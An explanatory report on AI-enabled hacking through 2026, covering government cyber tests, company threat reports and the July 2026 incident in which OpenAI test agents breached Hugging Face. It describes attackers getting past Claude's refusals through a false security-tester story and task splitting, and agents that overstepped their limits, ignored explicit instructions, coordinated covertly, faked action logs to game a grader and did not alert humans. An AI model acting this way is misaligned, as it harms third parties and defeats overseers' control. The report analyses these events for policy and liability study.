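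Other tests fill some of these gaps. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran models against a defended Windows network and scored them by what the network's security logs recorded. Only Claude Mythos gained full control of the network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several models to search a defended copy of their own cloud platform for weaknesses. They found a previously unnoticed setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, AISI reported in July 2026.

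GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy but was less successful against real products. Irregular, a private testing company, gave it security challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39 percent on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### Cheaper and open-weight models

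AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so members of the public using the same models would get more refusals. Safeguards offer much weaker protection on open-weight models, because anyone can download and change the models' parameters. After release, developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, ban users or withdraw the model.

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI similarly rated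 the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, then five months old. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that Anthropic had also used, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Chinese open-weight models stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, and by July they had not yet matched the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April.

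Open-weight models' lower prices narrow the practical gap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. V4-Pro was a poor substitute on the range, where it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW saw the same effect in its own tests. By August 2026, most cheap models could complete moderately complex tasks, and with enough time they sometimes overtook the leading models. Six months earlier, they had tended to get lost in long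 tasks, so extra attempts were of little use.

### What the tests gave policymakers

When ministers set up the institute in 2023, the UK government argued that states could not make effective policy on AI without understanding it better. The tests let officials compare rival companies' models. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's results in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had done about as well on the same expert tasks, and AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. This made it harder for sceptics to dismiss Mythos Preview as one company's publicity. The institutes also published failures, which companies have less reason to publicise when launching a product. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows that the range was hard, and that OpenAI's models gained the ability to solve it in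 the second half of 2026. The tests also covered Chinese models, about which officials could learn very little from American companies' safety reports.

Government testers can also draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, as AISI pointed out in 2024. But they are not fully independent. They need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off, and the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. Testing can also be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its AI agents acted against real people, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume.

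Britain's NCSC drew on the Zero Energy result the day it came out, telling organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies reported that the agency considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date and wanted internet-facing systems patched within hours. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, but warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably defeat any well-secured organisation. It also expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. Counting AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November would put that between March and June.

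A week earlier, the NCSC had reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, often cheap open models, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new. They used AI to work faster and at lower cost against organisations that had neglected basic security, and did not need the kind of original research that the models carried out in Zero Energy.

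## Company reports of hackers using AI

Most public evidence of how attackers use AI comes from the companies that run the models. A hacker's requests to ChatGPT or Claude pass through the company's servers, where filters and investigators can examine them. The company can ban the account and describe the case in a threat-intelligence report. These reports concern real attackers and victims. A break-in also leaves records on the victim's computers that investigators can compare with the attacker's requests, which is seldom possible with biological misuse. But the company decides which cases to publish, and outsiders rarely see the underlying evidence.

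### From research assistant to intruder

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five hacking groups tied to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China were using chatbots. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a Russian military intelligence group asked about satellite communications and radar and got help with simple scripts. North Korean hackers looked up experts on their country, drafted emails probably meant to deceive such people, and asked about a publicly known flaw in Microsoft software. An Iranian group generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website. One of the two Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused its requests for malicious code.

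In all these cases the AI supplied information, text or snippets of code, and people did the hacking. Microsoft and OpenAI had seen no significant attacks that used the models they monitored, and Microsoft compared AI to any other productivity tool. But a hacker unknown to Microsoft would not have appeared in the results, because Microsoft started from the infrastructure of attackers it already tracked and passed its findings to OpenAI.

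Attackers gave AI a larger role in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an extortion case that the company had identified in June and called "vibe hacking", a term for giving an AI agent a general goal and letting it work out the steps. The attacker got into networks through compromised remote-access connections and used Claude for the operation that followed, but people still directed the work closely. In November, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat-intelligence group, reported that attackers had begun using malware that calls on an AI model while it runs and changes its behaviour as a result.

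### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002. It did not publish its evidence for attributing the campaign to China.

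The hackers chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked harmless by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences, which legitimately involves many of the same tasks.

In one typical sequence Anthropic described, Claude scanned the target's systems and found a flaw that let an outsider make the target's server send requests for them. It looked up ways to exploit the flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack, and Claude then broke in and began mapping the internal network. The sequence took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes. In another example, Claude used stolen credentials to enter a database, copied account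 details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its intelligence value. That took two to six hours, after which a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The percentage measures labour and is little guide to who was in control, since people picked the victims, authorised each break-in and decided what to steal. Anthropic did not say whether its estimate included the work of building the attack system, which may have taken skilled programmers a long time.

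Only "a handful" of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded, though Anthropic said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

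The hackers' cover story worked for a while, but the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### Can outsiders trust the account?

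According to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*, some security researchers wanted more technical detail so that organisations could prepare for similar attacks. Others questioned how much human expertise had gone into guiding the model and checking its work.

The complaint about detail is serious because investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic's 13-page report on GTG-1002 contained none. The company replied in part that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. That may have protected the victims, but it gave independent researchers nothing to check. The public summary also contained an error. Anthropic first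 wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", a rate hundreds of times too high, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It sells AI to defenders, and its report advised security teams to adopt AI. But the company also admitted that spies had tricked their way past its safeguards and used its product to break into government agencies, and it volunteered the model's mistakes. A company inventing a flattering story would probably have left those details out. The House Homeland Security Committee took the account largely on trust. In its letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive to a December 2025 hearing, the committee called the case "consequential for U.S. homeland security" and cited only Anthropic's report and one *Wall Street Journal* article in the footnotes (House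 Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

The hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which is a good reason to doubt that Claude had invented any new form of attack. Anthropic had not claimed that it did, and argued that the danger came from combining common tools automatically. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) returned to the case seven months later with data on other banned users. GTG-1002 had used 30 recognised hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium-risk. Anthropic still gave it the maximum risk score of 100, because it had linked the techniques into an operation that Claude could run mostly by itself. This is a reasonable answer to the doubt about ordinary tools, but it also comes from Anthropic and adds no outside confirmation.

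Anthropic's later reports are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes attackers' internet addresses, web domains and malware names. It also describes Russian spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published its own report on the same method in July, which supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI did still rests on its own records.

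### A zero-day developed by criminals

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit developed using AI, the first such case it had identified. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that many systems require after a password. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once.

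Google inferred the AI model's role from the exploit, a Python script, because it did not have the criminals' conversations with the model. The script contained many textbook-style explanatory comments, detailed help menus, and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but did not believe the model was its own, Gemini.

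This evidence better supports the claim that a model wrote the script than the claim that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, and the comments would look the same. Google's argument that a model found it depends on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception that wrongly trusted certain requests. Fuzzers would probably have missed this because it never made the program crash. A language model has a better chance of noticing it because it can compare what the code is evidently meant to do with what it does. This makes Google's conclusion plausible but does not rule out that a person found the flaw.

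Google told the software's makers, who released a fix, and said its intervention "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation of the exploit probably also interfered with its use. The case is good evidence that criminals had begun to use AI to build zero-day exploits, but it does not count as a damaging attack.

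Google also saw state hackers using AI to work on vulnerabilities. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them, building up a stock of exploits that Google thought would be impractical to manage without AI. Other hackers experimented with an add-on for Claude containing more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases from a Chinese bug-reporting site, which could help a model recognise similar mistakes in new code. Google also examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe to achieve a goal set by its human operators.

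### Agents that run most of an operation

By the autumn of 2026, Google and Anthropic were describing attacks in which AI agents did most of the technical work. In one case from the spring, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud account and gave an AI coding tool a prompt and prepared instructions. The agents planned, built and launched a large campaign to steal login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told reporters, according to ITPro, that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

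Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows how five groups divided the work.

| Group | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian spies | Checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did | Chose targets, directed intrusions and refined the AI's instructions |
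| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters | In one breach, did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and extorted victims |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking hackers | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and wrote and tested exploits | Built the system and took a direct part in break-ins at Chinese organisations |
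| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested web applications for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision | Set the limits of each attack and sought money for stolen data |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published the data |

Some of these groups did far more damage than the criminals with the zero-day. The Russian spies took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The hacktivist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations and ran the whole campaign on AI access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The Chinese-speaking group searched network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

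Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some of the hackers had skills before they used Claude. Anthropic linked the Russian spies to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Two of the Chinese-speaking hackers were computing students, but one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The report better supports the claim that attacks now require fewer people. It describes individuals running operations against dozens of victims that Anthropic believes would once have needed a team.

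It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of danger, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the hacking cases involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, so the damage came from models already behind the frontier. Anthropic credits its safeguards for keeping the stronger models out of these cases, although it could also have missed some misuse.

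On November 16, the newest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of cooperating agents. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) introduced the findings under the heading "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That post also promotes a Google security product, so its heading deserves more caution than the underlying cases.

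### Old attacks at lower cost

In the spring or summer of 2026, Jiwon Lim of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that AI mostly makes existing attacks faster, cheaper and easier. She held that fears of autonomous attacks were drawing attention away from this more ordinary problem. The security company CrowdStrike had counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most of the attacks relied on familiar methods. CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness when a Russian group built an AI model into its LAMEHUG malware. Two families of ransomware had the same encryption flaws because both came from templates that a criminal chatbot had generated.

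On this view, AI helps moderately skilled hackers most. They can spot a model's mistakes, which beginners often cannot, but they lack the staff of a major intelligence service. North Korea's fraudulent IT workers, who get remote jobs at Western companies under false names, are an example. The fraud depends on people at every stage, but they use AI to alter photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the coding, which lets each of them hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI confirmed that these workers had used its models for job applications and coding assignments.

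Lim regarded GTG-1002 as an important exception and the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 as more typical. In that breach, a single capable hacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scan hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly, but still directed every stage. Claude at first refused to help, but the hacker got around the refusal and was carrying out live attacks within 40 minutes.

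The later reports support half of this argument. Anthropic wrote in September that the attacks it had seen used familiar methods, namely stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. But Lim's judgement that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" is now out of date. By September, Anthropic was describing agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, and it had found spies, criminals and activists using agents this way.

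An old kind of attack can still be a serious problem when AI reduces the work it takes. A criminal will ignore a small company that could pay only a modest ransom if breaking in takes a week of skilled work, but the same company becomes worth attacking if agents can do it in three hours. Faster attacks also make the patch gap more dangerous. Lim therefore recommended quicker patching, stronger identity checks and networks divided so that one stolen password does not give access to everything. She advised policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases.

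### How common, on which models and with what effect?

The reports give little idea of how common AI-assisted hacking is. Anthropic called its September cases the most notable and novel it had found, and said that they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 67 percent sought help with malware, while only 6.5 percent used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. So most were using AI to prepare attacks, and GTG-1002 was unusual. But the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify and did not say how many others the company had banned, so the sample cannot show what share of all attackers, or of all Claude users, behaves this way.

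In the study, the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Anthropic calculates the rating by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. With addition, a user who builds working malware can score highly even if nobody has used it on a victim. Adding the points is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but higher scores do not necessarily mean more harm. The researchers also acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the increase.

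CrowdStrike's 89 percent figure has a different weakness. If Hultquist is right that practically all attackers now use AI, a count of attacks by "AI-using adversaries" would have risen as existing hackers adopted it, even if the total number of attacks had stayed the same.

Companies also cannot monitor downloaded open-weight models, so their reports probably omit many of the attacks with cheap open models that the NCSC noticed in November 2026. Google never identified the model behind the criminals' zero-day. Even on monitored services, criminals using stolen access keys can hide their requests among the legitimate owner's. The published cases are therefore a minimum, and probably overrepresent attackers who were careless or who wanted the best American models enough to risk detection.

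Uplift, the extra ability that attackers gained from AI, is the hardest thing to establish. Anthropic defines it as the harm done with AI beyond what would have been done without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But Anthropic sees only the operation with AI. Without AI, the Russian spies might have stolen the same records more slowly, or might have run out of time and left half of their targets alone. Microsoft made one of the few direct comparisons and, according to CSIS, found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI than on traditional ones. That is a large effect on one early step of an attack, but it does not show how many more break-ins followed, since a victim who clicks may still refuse to enter a password, or have security software that blocks the malware.

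## Break-ins by AI agents during testing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Cyber Daily reported that the company detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and said it matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models.

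### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the set of 898 published flaws on which Anthropic had also tested its models. Each agent had to exploit one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They also found a way onto the internet.

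Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

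On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. A few agents coordinated the rest and assigned them parts of the work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected passwords and keys for other company systems. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reported that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in total and also used accounts on four public services.

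Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in three days later. Meanwhile, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI stopped the tests only after that, in response to an alarm. The next day, it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked.

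METR's investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, with many in both groups. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, and they already had answers that would have passed.

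The investigators' conclusions about motive are less certain than their counts. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

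### Similar cases at other developers

By early August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed whether its models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also mentions a disclosure by Meta. By December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) listed Google among the developers whose models had carried out such hacks. Britain's AISI had similar trouble in its own tests. The problem was therefore not limited to OpenAI, although the Hugging Face attack is by far the best documented case.

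### Why "misuse" and "accident" both fit badly

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, and no such person has been identified in the Hugging Face case. The case also differed from an ordinary computer accident, such as a faulty update that crashes a hospital's machines, because the AI searched for weaknesses in a particular company, tried stolen passwords and changed its approach when one failed. Lawyers at the British firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that US hacking law would probably have prohibited the same acts if a human had carried them out.

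British officials had classed cyberattacks as misuse in 2023 and treated loss of control as a separate danger, but this attack resulted from a loss of control.

### Disobedient models or weak containment?

Some people who studied the attack saw it mainly as a case of models acting against their operators' wishes. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The best evidence for this view is that the agents recorded that they were breaking their instructions. Each agent's ExploitGym prompt included an instruction to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in anyway. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. At least 96 of the roughly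 1,300 records also contained small tests of a method for faking the log of an agent's actions.

A few agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Their refusals show that an agent in the same position could recognise the problem and stop. The agents that faked logs meant them for the automated grader, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, so the evidence does not suggest a revolt against human control.

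Other experts blamed the people who ran the tests. One told *Scientific American* that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had "not gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argued that talk of rogue models shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment properly. They concluded that much of the near-term risk from AI hacking comes from how people contain and deploy the models.

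OpenAI's own reports support much of this argument:

- The company had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.
- On June 27, a security alarm led staff to agents that were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
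- After agents crashed that service on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing within days.

The calculation about monitors makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the company had improved the monitors after learning what to look for. The June alarm is also a reason to doubt that an earlier warning would have been enough, since staff received it and let the test continue.

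The agents noted the limit in their instructions and ignored it, so Woodward and Rogoyski go too far when they write that the models "did what they had been instructed to do". The researchers are right that nothing reliably enforced the limit. Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, and the models' behaviour explains why they tried. That behaviour also had human causes, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced them.

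When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered a lot. But with tens of thousands of agents running at once, some could still attempt attacks even after a hundredfold drop.

### Who is liable?

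The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In most of the 2026 cases, nobody had asked an agent to break in anywhere. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack the practice targets in ExploitGym, which they were entitled to do. The staff may have been careless about where else the agents could go, but the law requires intent. Tucker reported that some legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden for this reason.

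The agents' own notes that Hugging Face was off limits may not be enough to prove criminal intent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that, under a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law, although its user might. A prosecutor would therefore still have to show what some person or company intended. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggested that Congress may need to act, and Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers asked whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence.

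Victims could sue for negligence, which does not require intent. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* noted that proving this would become easier as incidents became more frequent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who doesn't want the animal to hurt anyone but is still responsible for leaving its cage unlocked.

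California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the hacking law, so he does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant supervision. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer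 hacking spree*, reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. Those reports may also help the state. OpenAI's admission that its monitors were not running on the tests bears directly on the claim about constant supervision, and the June 27 alarm bears on whether the company could have foreseen the attack. Bonta still has to persuade a court that a company's internal testing can be a public nuisance.

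### What the incidents added to the case for cyber policy

Most reports of criminals and spies using AI rely on one company's account, but the evidence for the Hugging Face attack comes from several sources. Outside investigators read the agents' records, and Hugging Face and OpenAI each traced the intrusion on their own systems. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure. The case is therefore unusually strong evidence that AI agents can plan and carry out a break-in without human direction.

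The Hugging Face break-in also partly addresses the objection that government tests mostly use simulated networks that nobody is defending. Hugging Face was a working company with its own security staff, who detected and removed the agents only after they had spread through several of the company's systems.

The incidents exposed a gap in policies aimed at hostile users. A developer can refuse a criminal's requests or ban the account, and a government can restrict a model's release. None of these measures would have prevented an attack by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, during a test to determine which safeguards a model would need. Woodward and Rogoyski argued that regulators were paying too little attention to how developers deploy and contain their models. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training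 or testing. Congressional hearings and a White House accord in September also followed the summer's incidents.

The attack is weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do, because few criminals could run tens of thousands of agents on a leading model for days. The known damage was also modest compared with the catastrophes some people predicted afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work, survive or escape the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quoted other security specialists who thought companies could manage the risk with familiar controls, such as limiting agents'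 permissions and watching what they do.

Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, dismissed the idea that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need enormous computers that exist only in data centres. That is a good argument against one kind of escape, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy their model, which was running on computers that OpenAI was paying for.

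## Why cyber misuse is easier to see than biological misuse

Governments may have turned their attention to hacking because AI made it more dangerous, or because hacking is easier to observe than work on a biological weapon. The case for the second explanation, the observability argument, has four premises:

- Cyberattacks happen often and leave records.
- Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by letting it hack something, without hurting anyone.
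- Testers cannot safely have a model help make a biological weapon, so they have to infer that ability from stand-ins.
- Policy follows events that people can see.

If all four are true, officials would learn more about hacking and act on it sooner even if the two dangers were equally large.

Among the main developments since January 2025, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks. Its finding on biological weapons was based on tests rather than observed attacks. It reported that several companies had added safeguards because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices.

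### Records of misuse

A hacker who copies a database usually leaves traces on the victim's computers, and the theft itself shows that the hacker meant harm. Biological research is harder to interpret, because a scientist studying a virus to make a vaccine may use the same equipment and ask the same questions as one who wants a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). The headline of Elgan's *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) therefore claims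 more than these cases can support.

Chat records can at least show that people are asking about dangerous pathogens. Hundreds of users around the world had put such questions to ChatGPT and similar models, and in several cases received detailed instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). But a question is weak evidence of a plot, and officials may never hear of it. The Israeli newspaper Maariv's *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט* reported that companies had blocked accounts over such questions without the authorities knowing.

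Open-weight models widen the gap in visibility between cyber and biological misuse, because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. When a hacker uses a downloaded model, the victim still has records of the break-in. When someone uses one to plan a biological attack, the only trace before the attack may be the conversation, which exists only on that person's computer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warned in *Beyond the Binary* against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that the models are safe.

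Records of cyberattacks show that a break-in happened, but often not who did it (as with GTG-1002) or how much AI helped (as with the criminals' zero-day exploit that Google found). The frequency of cyberattacks therefore doesn't mean that well-documented attacks using AI are also frequent.

### Doing the thing, or something like it

Hacking tests closely resemble real hacking. In Britain's Zero Energy test, models had to break into a simulated company network, and testers could repeat the attempt many times. Simulated networks are still only an approximation, because they lack human defenders. The tests are also not always safe, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at the time.

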